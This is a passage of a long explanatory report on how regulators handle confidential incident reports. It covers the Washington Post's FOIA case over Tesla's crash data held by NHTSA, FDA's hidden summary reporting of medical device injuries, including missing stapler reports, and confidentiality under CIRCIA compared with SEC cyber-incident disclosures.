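| Tesla's hardware and software versions | Exemption 4 | NHTSA may withhold |
| Tesla's narratives | Exemption 4 | NHTSA may withhold |
| Tesla's ODD field | Exemption 4 | Harm still in dispute |
| Other manufacturers' information | Exemption 4 | NHTSA had not justified its redactions |
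| Crash locations | Exemption 6, personal privacy | The judge needed more facts |

The judge rejected the Post's argument about dashboards, holding that a driver's ability to see individual data points, such as the car's version, on a phone or touch screen does not destroy the confidentiality of the same information when Tesla gives it to the government in aggregate. This makes sense because one owner knows only one version and perhaps one crash, while a rival would want the whole table, which no one could easily assemble by asking thousands of owners. The reasoning would be less convincing for a request about a single crash, where the driver may already have told the police or a reporter which version the car was running.

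The aggregation argument is also weaker for narratives, because each one describes a separate event. Gates's declaration gave other reasons for keeping them confidential, including that competitors could learn how Tesla investigates crashes and how its software works. Mealey's summary records a finding that disclosing the narratives would cause competitive harm.

FOIA also requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt part, and the judge found that NHTSA had met this duty. That finding matters a great deal when one sentence of a narrative describes a filter and the rest describes a road, a car and an injury. Courts in Washington presume that an agency has complied unless the requester produces evidence to the contrary, which is hard to do without seeing the text. A judge can read the withheld text in private, which would be the most direct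 way to check whether a narrative contains anything that Tesla could not safely publish.

Tesla and NHTSA did not establish that disclosing whether a car was inside its operational design domain would cause foreseeable harm. FOIA Advisor describes the redaction as improper but also notes a genuine dispute of fact over whether disclosure would cause harm. The judge therefore refused to approve the redaction on the existing evidence, and the parties still had to resolve that dispute before the Post could be sure of getting the data. This result shows that the 2016 foreseeable-harm requirement has some force, because a company that shows it keeps this information private must still explain what a competitor would do with it.

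For manufacturers other than Tesla, NHTSA relied on their requests for confidential treatment and its own decisions granting them. The judge accepted that these might indicate how the companies treated the information, but held that they did not meet the agency's burden alone. Tesla's own evidence had filled the gaps in NHTSA's declaration, but the agency had nothing comparable for the other manufacturers.

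The same court found a similar weakness in another case it decided that day. The National Cancer Institute had withheld records about a medical journal's publication and later retraction of an article. Its witness did not explain how they knew what the journal customarily kept private, so the judge declined to approve the use of Exemption 4 and allowed the institute to file more evidence. In both cases, the agency's assertion was not enough to establish what a company customarily kept private. A firm with lawyers and a willing witness therefore has a better chance of keeping its reports secret than a firm that ignores the lawsuit, even if their reports contain the same kind of detail.

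NHTSA withheld the coordinates, addresses and postcodes of crashes to protect the people involved. The judge thought their privacy interest was at most "barely greater than de minimis", meaning barely more than trivial, because the spreadsheet data do not identify anyone by themselves. The judge found the public interest in the locations "not insignificant", but wanted more information about privacy before weighing the two. The judge was sensible to wait, because a reader might identify a driver by matching an address to a local news story. A less exact location would reduce that risk, but would be less useful to someone studying a particular junction.

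No appeal or later order on the fields left open has been reported. The ruling comes from a trial court, so it does not bind other judges.

### Whether past approvals should count

NHTSA had "routinely" granted Tesla's confidentiality requests, with few exceptions. The judge held that this practice gave Tesla "reasonable and actual reliance interests". The judge also agreed with other judges in Washington that government assurances are relevant to whether information is confidential.

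This is somewhat circular, because if the agency approves requests with little scrutiny, its approvals strengthen the company's position in court, and a win in court makes the next approval easier. Courts should weigh a past approval by how carefully the agency examined the request. Tesla's letters in December 2024, December 2025 and March 2026 open in nearly identical terms, although they cover different requests for data, one about 22 crashes and another about eight. In the March letter, Tesla says it treats the material as "private, or at least closely held", the Supreme Court's phrase for confidential information. An approval based on such a letter gives a judge little evidence of whether a particular narrative contains anything sensitive.

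Reliance usually means that someone acted differently because of a promise. The order compelled Tesla to file, so Tesla could not have filed because it expected secrecy. But it may have written fuller narratives than it would have written for publication, and releasing those without warning would be unfair. This is a good reason to protect reports Tesla has already filed, but not future ones, because NHTSA could announce that it will no longer accept claims covering a whole narrative, and Tesla could write its reports accordingly.

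Tesla's later release of narratives about its robotaxi crashes might also make it harder for the company to rely on its old practice. A requester could argue that Tesla no longer customarily keeps every crash narrative private. Tesla could answer that robotaxis and customers' cars are different products, and that it has kept the narratives about customers' cars private. Under the *Argus Leader* test, a judge would have to decide how broadly to define the kind of information at issue.

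### The regulator's power to release confidential data

Information that qualifies for Exemption 4 can still be released, because the exemption permits an agency to withhold it but does not itself require the agency to. The main prohibition comes from the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law that bars federal officials from releasing confidential business information unless another law authorises it.

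Congress has provided such authority for vehicles. The federal vehicle safety law (49 U.S.C. § 30167(b)) requires the Secretary of Transportation to disclose information related to a defect, or to a failure to meet a safety standard, if the Secretary decides that disclosure will help carry out the rules on notifying owners and recalling vehicles. This duty is in addition to the requirements of FOIA. NHTSA, which acts for the Secretary, must normally give the company ten working days' notice, with reasons, so that the company can object.

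This qualifies NHTSA's statement that the law prohibits it from releasing material that a company claims as confidential. Suppose the agency found that the fire engine crash was one of nine with the same cause. It could decide that owners needed to know about the radar filter and release that part of the narrative, even if the filter setting had real commercial value. The decision would depend on whether disclosure would help with the recall rather than whether a competitor might benefit.

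Many crashes involving driver assistance have nothing to do with a defect, so the condition about defects prevents NHTSA from using this provision to publish every narrative just because researchers would find them helpful. Tesla's case for secrecy is weaker where the agency is already investigating. The data on eight crashes that Tesla sent in March 2026 went into the file of a defect investigation into how Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility, so the connection to a possible defect is clear. But the agency still decides whether to use the power, and a newspaper would have difficulty forcing it to do so because the power depends on the agency's own judgement about recalls.

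### Suits to block release

Companies can also sue to stop an agency from releasing a document, as Sikorsky and Pratt & Whitney did. In these "reverse FOIA" suits, the company usually argues that the release would violate the Trade Secrets Act. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sunoco Pipeline L.P. v. DOT* describes a suit in which a pipeline company challenged the Department of Transportation's decision to release documents. In September 2023 the judge refused the government's request to dismiss the case, holding that Sunoco had adequately alleged both that the release would violate the Act and that its modelling data were commercial. The decision only let the case proceed, but a delay can help a company a lot if the documents concern a current controversy.

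States have their own records laws, and *Waymo v. California DMV* (2022) shows how such a suit can work for automated driving. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had applied to California's Department of Motor Vehicles for permission to deploy its cars, and someone then requested the application under the state's public records law. The department first released a version with Waymo's redactions. After the requester objected to them, the department told Waymo that it would release the full text unless the company obtained a court order.

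Waymo sued in January 2022 to keep parts of its answers to regulators secret. These included how its cars handle emergencies, how the company analyses collisions, and how steep hills, tight curves and tunnels limit the vehicles. Waymo argued that rivals could use the answers and that publication would discourage companies from being open with regulators. In February, a state judge in Sacramento granted a preliminary injunction, which kept the material secret while the case continued.

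Waymo's claim covered an application rather than an incident report, and parts of it were probably stronger than a claim over a crash narrative, because a company's plan for handling emergencies may reveal years of design work. But San Francisco residents might also have wanted to read the redacted answers before driverless taxis arrived on their steep streets. In a suit like this, the company faces an agency that may have little reason to defend disclosure, and the person who requested the records is not automatically a party. If the agency doesn't argue for release, the judge may hear a detailed account of commercial harm and very little about public safety.

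Companies can sometimes stop or delay a release without suing. In February 2025, Reuters asked the city of Austin for records about Tesla's planned robotaxi service. On 1 April, a city official told Reuters that "third parties" had asked the city to withhold the records, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Moves To Block City Of Austin From Releasing Robotaxi Information* (2025). But an objection in one place does not prevent the release of copies held elsewhere. After a fatal crash in Arizona involving Full Self-Driving, a state police officer downloaded the dashcam video from the Tesla, and a public records request later made it public.

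## What happened when medical device reports were exempted, summarised or redacted?

US medical device makers kept millions of incidents out of public view without having to claim trade secrets. For about twenty years, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let some of them report injuries and malfunctions in spreadsheets that it did not publish. Surgeons, hospital buyers and researchers continued to search the public database, and most did not know how much was missing from it.

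### Who must report, and what FDA removes

The US regulation 21 CFR Part 803 requires a manufacturer to report any death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction that could lead to one. The manufacturer has 30 days after learning of the event, or five working days for certain high-risk events, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Importers must report deaths and serious injuries to FDA. Hospitals and other facilities that use devices must report deaths to both FDA and the manufacturer, but they generally report serious injuries only to the manufacturer. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily. Manufacturers submit more than 95% of the reports, so most of what the public can learn about a device's failures comes from the company that sells it.

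FDA receives over two million reports a year and puts them in MAUDE, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database, which has been open to the public since 1999. Each report has narratives and coded fields for the device, the problem and the effect on the patient. The search page covers the last ten years, and older reports are in files that anyone can download.

Section 803.9 requires FDA to delete trade secrets, confidential commercial information and private personal details from device reports before publishing them. Section 20.61 of FDA's general rules defines the two commercial categories. According to FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, "(b)(4)" replaces deleted commercial information, such as what a product is made of, and "(b)(6)" replaces personal information, such as a date of birth. Both marks refer to FOIA exemptions,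 so readers can tell why the text was deleted. FDA also removes the identity of whoever reported the event and of the hospital where it happened, according to its *MDR Data Files*.

FDA's redaction of unique device identifiers has been contentious. An identifier has one part for the model and another for details such as the serial number. RAPS reported that Madris Tomes, a former FDA manager who now runs a search service for device reports, called on the agency to stop redacting the identifier. FDA now publishes the part for the model and redacts the serial number, much as NHTSA withholds the end of a vehicle identification number.

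Even complete reports do not show how often a device fails. FDA warns against using MAUDE to calculate failure rates, because many events go unreported, the agency has not verified the causes, and the data do not include how often people use each device. Under section 803.16, a report is not an admission that the device caused the harm. That should make manufacturers somewhat less guarded, though a plaintiff's lawyer can still read the narrative.

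Section 803.19 matters more than any of these deletions because it lets a manufacturer ask FDA for an exemption from the reporting rules, or for a different way of reporting. If FDA agrees, an event may have no public report of its own.

### The case for summaries

FDA used this power to create alternative summary reporting. The agency says the programme began in 1997, while Larry Kessler, a former official who proposed it, says it launched in 2000. He described its origins in KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, the 2019 investigation that exposed it. After scandals over under-reporting, device companies faced criminal penalties, and thousands of reports began to arrive each month for about 15 people to review. Kessler called the work "mind-numbing" because so many of the reports were alike.

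He suggested that makers of certain devices send a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year instead. Reviewers could then look for new problems, or for a sudden rise in old ones. This is a good argument, because an analyst who opens the five-hundredth report of the same dead battery learns almost nothing from it and has less time for an unfamiliar injury. FDA was still making the argument in February 2019, when its guidance promised "a more holistic view of reportable event trends", as quoted in KFF Health News' *Device-Safety Experts To FDA*.

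But none of this requires secrecy. Kessler recalled that FDA at first published the short list of exempted devices, and he did not know why it had stopped. FDA says it did not publish the reports themselves because companies had not submitted them in a format that worked with MAUDE. No company had to justify confidentiality by explaining how a competitor could use the information, so officials had no such explanation to judge.

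FDA granted 108 exemptions to individual manufacturers over the life of the programme, according to Medical Device Network. Companies reported about 431,000 events under the exemptions in 2014 and 481,000 in 2017. KFF Health News counted at least 1.1 million from 2016 to early 2019.

The spreadsheets also contained less than an ordinary report. They had columns for the manufacturer, the model, the type of event and a coded problem, but none for a narrative. Only some reports on silicone breast implants had to include the date of the event. Unlike NHTSA, which receives the crash narratives it redacts, FDA did not routinely receive narratives for these events, so it usually had none to release.

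Hardly anyone outside the agency knew about the programme, and even Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, said he had never heard of it. None of the device experts at the ECRI Institute, a nonprofit that advises hospitals on device safety, had heard of it either. Companies with exemptions had a commercial reason to keep quiet about them. Christine Posin, a former manager at a device firm, said that sales representatives could print out only the public reports and use them to persuade a doctor to switch products.

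### What a surgeon could learn about staplers

A surgical stapler cuts tissue and seals it with staples. If it fails to seal a major blood vessel, the patient can bleed to death. Douglas Kwazneski was helping with an appendix operation in Pittsburgh when the stapler locked up. He later searched MAUDE for similar failures and said "there was nothing". But more than two-thirds of the leading surgeons he surveyed had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2013 he published an article calling the problem "unacknowledged".

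Most of FDA's stapler reports were in the spreadsheets, not in MAUDE. MAUDE received 18 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions in 2011. In 2016 it received 84, while companies sent nearly 10,000 malfunction reports through the hidden programme. A surgeon searching MAUDE for 2016 reports would have found less than 1% of what FDA held. Knowing that many events go unreported would not have helped the surgeon much, because companies had reported these events to FDA.

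Comparing brands was even riskier. Medtronic, which owns the stapler maker Covidien, used the exemption until July 2017. Ethicon, the other major manufacturer, said it had not used it. If so, a hospital comparing the two in MAUDE would have seen Ethicon's malfunctions but few of Covidien's. The end of the exemption then distorted the trend over time. Medtronic's public reports of problems with staples, which it files separately from stapler reports, rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018. Anyone who did not know about the exemption could have concluded that the staples had suddenly become much worse.

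There were a few public clues to the missing reports. Deaths still had to go into MAUDE, where Medtronic had reported more than 250 related to staplers or staples since 2001, a strangely high number given that only a few dozen malfunctions appeared each year. In 2004, S. Lori Brown, an FDA official, also wrote in a surgical journal that stapler makers had sent the programme more than 5,100 reports in its first 28 months. But a surgeon checking a device before an operation has little reason to look for a fifteen-year-old article on how FDA collects reports.

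FDA began a review of stapler safety soon after the KFF Health News investigation, and by October 2021 it had moved staplers into a category with closer oversight. The agency had been receiving the stapler reports for almost two decades by then. Publicity may have mattered as much as the data, but the case still suggests that keeping a full copy in the regulator's files is not enough to protect patients.

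### Exemptions for lawsuits and registries

FDA created two other exemptions that could cover more serious events. One was for injuries a company learned about from lawsuits. Makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports the pelvic organs, could file one public injury report and attach a spreadsheet that went only to FDA. One spreadsheet listed 1,175 injured patients. Eight mesh makers sent FDA nearly 12,000 injury reports under this exemption in 2017.

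Researchers at Johns Hopkins University complained that the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot was reporting suspiciously few injuries. Within months, the company received the same exemption. It then filed a single report covering about 1,400 alleged injuries, some nearly ten years old. Homa Alemzadeh, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, was using MAUDE data to build software that would detect errors during robotic surgery, without knowing about the exemption.

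The other exemption covered events, including deaths, recorded in registries, which are databases that medical societies use to track patients with a particular device. Edwards Lifesciences, which makes the Sapien 3 heart valve, put as many as 297 deaths into one filing, and Abbott put up to 347 into one for its MitraClip heart device. FDA confirmed that it had created this exemption without public notice or regulations.

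Edwards said the arrangement prevented several sources from reporting the same event, and Abbott said the registry had removed patients' identities, which made duplicates hard to spot. This was a reasonable concern, because people use the database for counting. But a company could avoid duplicates and still publish a line for each death with the patient's age, how long the device had been implanted and what went wrong, where the registry recorded them. Anyone who wanted those details had to make a FOIA request, which could take up to two years.

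### What FDA released in 2019

FDA had begun to scale back the alternative summary exemptions in 2017. It revoked most of them and required the remaining companies to file a public companion report with the total number of events. In June 2019 it ended the programme and published the old spreadsheets. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 5.7 million incidents. FDA's total is over six million records, but that includes updates to earlier reports.

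| Device | Incidents in the release |
|---|---|
| Blood glucose meters | 2.4 million |
| Dental implants | 2.1 million |
| Breast implants | Nearly 500,000 |
| Surgical staplers | More than 66,000 |

These figures partly support FDA's account of the programme. Glucose meters and dental implants, which are both very common, make up almost four-fifths of the total. About a tenth of Americans have diabetes. Reading each of those reports would have taken a very long time. But the devices FDA later regulated more strictly were the staplers, which made up only about 1% of the release, so the volume of reports was a poor guide to which ones outsiders needed to see.

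The release also showed that companies had not always followed the programme's rules. Alternative summaries could not include deaths, apart from certain sudden deaths in patients who had had particular heart valves for at least five years. The files contained 176 deaths, and 59 did not meet that exception. KFF Health News found corrections for only eight. FDA replied that the ineligible deaths were 0.001% of all reports, which is correct but is little evidence of whether anyone was checking. Some of these entries may have been mistakes. Medtronic said that a patient whose death it had listed under an insulin pump had died of a stroke and pneumonia.

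FDA left one important field out of the release, the codes for what had happened to the patient. Readers could see that a breast implant had ruptured, but not whether the patient had later developed cancer, a question many people were asking about implants at the time. Tomes complained that FDA had redacted these codes and asked how the public could understand the data without them. FDA added such codes to MAUDE in September 2020 and to the old summaries in February 2022, more than two and a half years after the release. A code for pain or infection seems unlikely to have revealed a commercial secret.

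### One record for 156 events

FDA already had a replacement, the Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program. Medtech Insight's *MDR Reporting* described how the agency had agreed, in negotiations over the fees that device companies pay it, to accept summaries for most types of device. The program began on 17 August 2018, according to Medtech Insight's *Makers Of An Array Of Devices Can Now Report Malfunctions In Summaries*. By 2019 it was open to more than 5,600 device types, or 87% of the total.

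The rules are tighter than the old ones. A company may summarise only malfunctions and must still report each death and serious injury separately. The summaries are filed quarterly and appear in MAUDE, and each gives the number of events it covers. A new kind of malfunction needs a separate, detailed report. However, a company with an eligible device needs no exemption and does not have to tell FDA that it will file summaries. FDA issued final guidance on the programme in August 2024. Medtech Insight's *Final Guidance Details FDA’s Summary Reporting Program* describes it as covering many low-risk devices, but KFF Health News found that it also covered cardiac stents, leadless pacemakers and mechanical heart valves.

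The summaries are public, but they can mislead anyone who counts records. KFF Health News gave the example of one record that covered 156 events. Suppose two infusion pumps each have 156 alarm failures in a quarter and each seriously injure four patients. The maker of pump A reports every failure separately, while the maker of pump B files one summary. Pump A would have far more records than pump B, even though both had the same number of failures and serious injuries.

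| | Pump A | Pump B |
|---|---|---|
| Events that happened | 160 | 160 |
| Records in MAUDE | 160 | 5 |
| Serious injuries as a share of records | 2.5% | 80% |
| Total after adding up the events in each record | 160 | 160 |

Counting records gives the false impression that pump A fails 32 times as often as pump B and that pump B's failures are far more dangerous. A reader who instead adds up MAUDE's "Number of Events Summarized" field will get the right total for both pumps, but only if the companies filled in the field correctly. If the maker of pump B entered 1 instead of 156, the reader would find five events and have no way to discover the other 155.

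*Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, November 2026) covers a BMJ study of summary reports. The study found that companies had wrongly labelled 11% of the reports as covering one event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count. It also found that device makers had come to rely more on summaries since FDA said it had ended the practice, because the agency had kept granting exemptions that it never made public. MAUDE displays an exemption number on such reports, so readers can tell that special terms apply, but they cannot look up terms that FDA has not published.

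The study's other findings are worse for FDA's argument that summaries are a way to handle problems it already understands well. In 57% of the summary reports, the company used a code for an event with no identified problem in the device or its use, and in 38% it chose "insufficient information" for the device problem. Either answer can be honest, since a manufacturer may examine a device and find nothing wrong, but a reviewer can't tell from either one whether the problem is one FDA already understands.

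### Late reports and missing dates

Companies also file many ordinary reports late. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, examined about 4.4 million initial reports that manufacturers filed between September 2019 and December 2022. Physician's Weekly (2025) gives the breakdown as 13,587 deaths, 1,552,268 injuries and 2,866,693 malfunctions. For each report, the researchers compared the date on which the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date on which FDA received the report. MedTech Dive summarised the results:

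| When FDA received the report | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| On time | 71% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because of missing or invalid dates | 15.5% |

The publisher's announcement, BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, put the number of late reports at over 1.2 million. Based on the shares in the table, only about 600,000 reports have dates that prove they were late. The larger figure seems to include reports with unusable dates, some of which may have been on time. The lower figure still includes serious events, with about 1,000 late reports concerning deaths and more than 198,000 concerning injuries, according to *Makers Drag Feet Reporting Medical Device Side Effects*.

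Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. As with redaction in the crash data, a few companies cause most of the problem, so a regulator could fix much of it by dealing with them. Unlike redacted text, the blank dates are missing from FDA's own copy too.

### Finding AI devices in MAUDE

Reports filed after a device goes on sale are especially important for medical AI because so little evidence exists beforehand. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials and publications on every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated only three for effects on outcomes such as death or hospital readmission.

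MAUDE is not well suited to filling this gap because it has no field that marks a device as using AI. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* searched all the reports up to 31 August 2024 for the names of AI devices and their manufacturers, then sorted the problems into the 27 top-level categories of an international coding system. One category, A11, covers all software, whether or not it uses AI. If Corvane's prescription agent were a medical device, its confusion of pounds with kilograms could be put in the same category as a frozen screen.

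A researcher would therefore need the narrative to tell whether a model had made a bad prediction or the software around it had crashed. Summaries compress the narrative more than any other part of the report. The narrative is also where a company is most likely to describe how its model works, so a "(b)(4)" redaction is easiest to justify there. Reports on simpler products have gaps too. *Thermal products dominate FDA adverse-event reports for electrophysical agents* covers 4,934 reports, mostly on heating pads and hot or cold packs, and 800 of them do not specify the reporter's country.

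### The move away from MAUDE, and access in Europe

FDA is replacing MAUDE with the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which will hold reports on all the products FDA regulates. It launched AEMS on 11 March 2026 and said that device reports would be added by the end of May. Chen's *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (2026), a consultant's guide, states that this happened on schedule. But MAUDE's search page was still online in July, when The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) used new monthly data from MAUDE. Researchers would be wise to check both systems. The data may also contain breaks, because FDA is dropping some adverse event codes, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026).

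The new system is meant to publish reports in real time, whereas MAUDE adds them once a month. FDA expects this to reduce FOIA requests for unreleased reports. Faster publication also leaves less time to remove confidential details, and Chen writes that FDA has added AI tools for redaction without saying which models they use. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, warned that "adverse event reporting should not be a crowdsourcing proposition", because the agency has not verified the reports. His concern is fair, but the stapler case suggests that withholding reports can mislead doctors at least as badly as publishing unverified ones.

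People in the European Union have a weaker right to see individual reports. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 gives national authorities and the European Commission access to the incident reports in EUDAMED, the EU's device database, but gives health professionals and the public only "appropriate levels of access". The regulation also lets manufacturers summarise similar serious incidents once they have agreed the format with the authorities, whereas the US voluntary programme allows summaries only of malfunctions. According to Chen, companies have had to register their devices in EUDAMED since 28 May 2026. Doctors can use a registration to check that a stapler is on the market, but not to find out how often it has failed to fire.

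## Why are most cyber incident reports kept confidential, and what does the public get instead?

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require companies in sectors such as energy, water and health care to report serious cyberattacks to the US government within three days. In return, Congress exempted all these reports from public records laws before any had been filed, and limited how regulators and courts can use them. Companies therefore don't have to show that a particular sentence is a trade secret. The public instead gets anonymised summaries from the government and, if the victim is a listed company, a statement that the company writes for its investors.

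### The bargain in the 2022 Act

The government used to rely on companies to report attacks voluntarily. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) says mandatory reporting grew out of concerns raised by two attacks. In one, discovered in 2020, hackers hid malicious code in an update to network software made by SolarWinds, a company with thousands of customers. In the other, in 2021, ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel pipeline.

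Under the U.S. Code, a company must report an attack to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The reports must describe the affected systems, the weakness the attackers exploited, the defences in place and the kinds of data taken. A ransom report must also give the amount and the payment instructions. The company must keep updating its report until it has resolved the incident.

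Suppose ransomware locks a hospital group's patient records because one remote login did not require a second proof of identity. The group must describe that weakness in its report, possibly before anyone has fixed it. The U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* sets out several protections the Act gives the report.

Nobody can obtain the report through FOIA, because the Act places it under Exemption 3, which covers records that another statute exempts from disclosure. State, tribal and local records laws don't apply either. An agency that withholds a record under Exemption 3 does not have to show foreseeable harm, the requirement that kept NHTSA from winning outright against the Washington Post. A judge would have little to decide except whether the document is the kind of report the Act describes.

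Filing also doesn't waive legal privilege or trade secret protection. Without this clause, an opponent in court might argue that the hospital group failed to guard its secrets when it described its network to the government.

A regulator may not use information obtained solely through the report to take enforcement action against the hospital group, unless that regulator expressly accepts reports to CISA in place of reports to itself. Reports may inform new cybersecurity regulations, and federal agencies can use them to identify threats, prevent deaths or prosecute the attackers.

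Patients cannot sue the group merely for filing the report, and no one can use the report, or any draft the group wrote solely to prepare it, as evidence in court. The login records exist for other reasons, so a patient's lawyer can still demand them and prove that the second check was missing, but without the group's own summary of what went wrong.

The Act treats a report as the company's commercial, financial and proprietary information "when so designated by the covered entity". The company does not have to give reasons or evidence, or get an official's approval. Corvane, by contrast, had to bracket words, substantiate its claim and wait for the chief counsel's decision. But the designation makes little difference to the public, because the FOIA exemption covers every report, designated or not.

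The Act also gives companies a reason to disclose incidents. If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report, it first asks for information, and an answer at that stage gets the same protection as a report. If the company has not answered adequately after 72 hours, CISA's director can issue a subpoena. The U.S. Code lets the director pass what the company discloses under subpoena to prosecutors or regulators, who may use it against the company.

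### What CISA must publish

The U.S. Code requires CISA to publish a quarterly report with "aggregated, anonymized observations, findings, and recommendations". CISA must also hide the victim's identity whenever it shares information from an incident report with other infrastructure operators or the public. Each year, it must publish how often it requested information from companies that had not reported and how often it issued subpoenas.

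Congressional leaders and two committees receive a monthly briefing that includes the total number of reports, trends in the attacks and known uses of the information. CISA may base its quarterly public report on the unclassified part of these briefings, but the Act doesn't require it to, so the public isn't guaranteed to learn even how many incidents companies reported.

This arrangement works fairly well for other potential victims. A hospital can block an internet address that attackers used elsewhere without knowing whom they attacked, and CISA must review each report immediately so that it can send such warnings. The arrangement is much less useful to a patient choosing a hospital, or to a researcher studying whether a company keeps suffering the same kind of attack. The Act directs CISA to look for ways to support academic research with the data but gives researchers no right of access.

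People may still learn of an attack from the company, because state laws generally require companies to notify anyone whose personal data is stolen. But an attack that stops a water plant without exposing personal data may not trigger this requirement.

### The final rule has not appeared

None of these reporting duties applies yet, because they start on dates that CISA must set in a final rule. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and then aimed for September 2026. It sent the final text to the White House for review on 1 October. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still under review on 10 November, when only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. The review can take up to 90 days, so it could last until the end of December.

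CISA has not released the draft, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a notice from the law firm Wiley. The proposed version covered any organisation in 16 sectors that was larger than a small business, and some smaller ones. Information technology is one of those sectors, so large AI developers would probably have to report attacks on their own systems.

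Companies still object to the proposed rule despite its promise of confidentiality. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists their objections, including that the rule would cover too many companies, flood CISA with minor incidents and collect sensitive information from victims. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that participants in June also worried about CISA holding details of many companies' networks and unrepaired weaknesses in one place. A FOIA exemption would not stop a hacker from stealing those details, so collecting fewer of them may protect companies better. CISA said it was open to suggestions for narrowing the contents of the reports.

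Companies also want to avoid reporting the same attack several times. The Act lets CISA accept a substantially similar report made to another federal agency, but the proposed rule did not identify any reports that would qualify. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

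### What listed companies tell investors

Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies in the United States to disclose serious attacks publicly under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form companies use to tell shareholders about major events. This disclosure has a different audience from the report to CISA and differs from it in almost every other respect.

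| | Report to CISA under the 2022 Act | Item 1.05 of Form 8-K |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read it | Government agencies | Anyone |
| Deadline | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes the attack happened | Four business days after the company finds the incident material |
| Company's name | Hidden from the public | Public |
| Weakness exploited and defences in place | Required, where applicable | The company may omit sensitive detail |

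An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the available information about the company. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) takes this definition from a Supreme Court case. The definition tests importance to shareholders, so an attack that delays operations at two hospitals might be material for a small hospital group but not for a large one, even if patients suffer equally in both cases.

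The company decides whether an incident is material, and the four days run from that decision. It must decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, but discovery, decision and filing can be days or weeks apart, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a vendor of filings data. The SEC can also allow a delay if the Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, though this is rare.

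The rule requires the statement to cover the incident's "nature, scope and timing" (quoted in Intelligize's *Cyber Disclosure Rules Yet to Cause Market Declines Once Feared*) and its likely effect on the business. The company can leave out technical details of its systems, weaknesses or planned response if publishing them would hinder that response. This exception is sensible because attackers can read the filing too. But unlike a redacted crash report, the filing doesn't show readers where the company left something out, and the SEC doesn't automatically receive a fuller version.

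### How informative the filings are

The law firm Debevoise (2025) counted 26 companies that reported an incident under Item 1.05 in the rule's first fourteen months. Many of the early filings stated that the incident had not had a material impact, which made it hard for investors to tell which incidents mattered. In May 2024, the SEC explained that Item 1.05 was only for material incidents. Companies then moved many of their announcements to Item 8.01, a voluntary category for other news. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that 41 companies had disclosed incidents since April 2024, 26 of them under Item 8.01 and 15 under Item 1.05. The Item 1.05 filings tended to include more detail about the affected systems and data.

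*Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) identified incidents from the text of the filings instead of their item labels. It found 309 filings about cyber incidents, only 48 of them under Item 1.05. A search for Item 1.05 alone would miss all the filings from before the rule took effect and about two thirds of those after it.

Share prices give some idea of whether investors learn anything from these filings. Block examined 54 filings by 36 companies and found that the share price fell 3.07% on average between the day before the filing and five trading days after it. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49%, while larger ones gained 0.43%. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because Block seems to have sorted companies by their value when he collected the data, so a company could have been counted as small because its shares had fallen. He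 also did not adjust for overall market movements. Still, if small companies do lose this much, they have a strong reason to decide that an incident isn't material.

Annual reports offer a longer record. Adams and Moore (2025), in *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?*, studied 61 listed companies that had suffered ransomware attacks between 2018 and 2021. They extracted 7,681 statements about cybersecurity from 314 annual reports and sorted them by hand. Only 75% of the companies ever mentioned ransomware. In reports for the year of the attack, 87% of the companies described some damage from cyber incidents, but only 55% described how they had responded. The typical report for that year had eleven statements about what might go wrong in future and five about damage.

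Some nondisclosure may be legitimate, because an attack can be too small to matter to investors. But a company that has just recovered from ransomware could tell readers much more by explaining how it recovered than by repeating that hackers are a threat. Adams and Moore describe much of this writing as boilerplate that managers and lawyers have screened and companies reuse each year.

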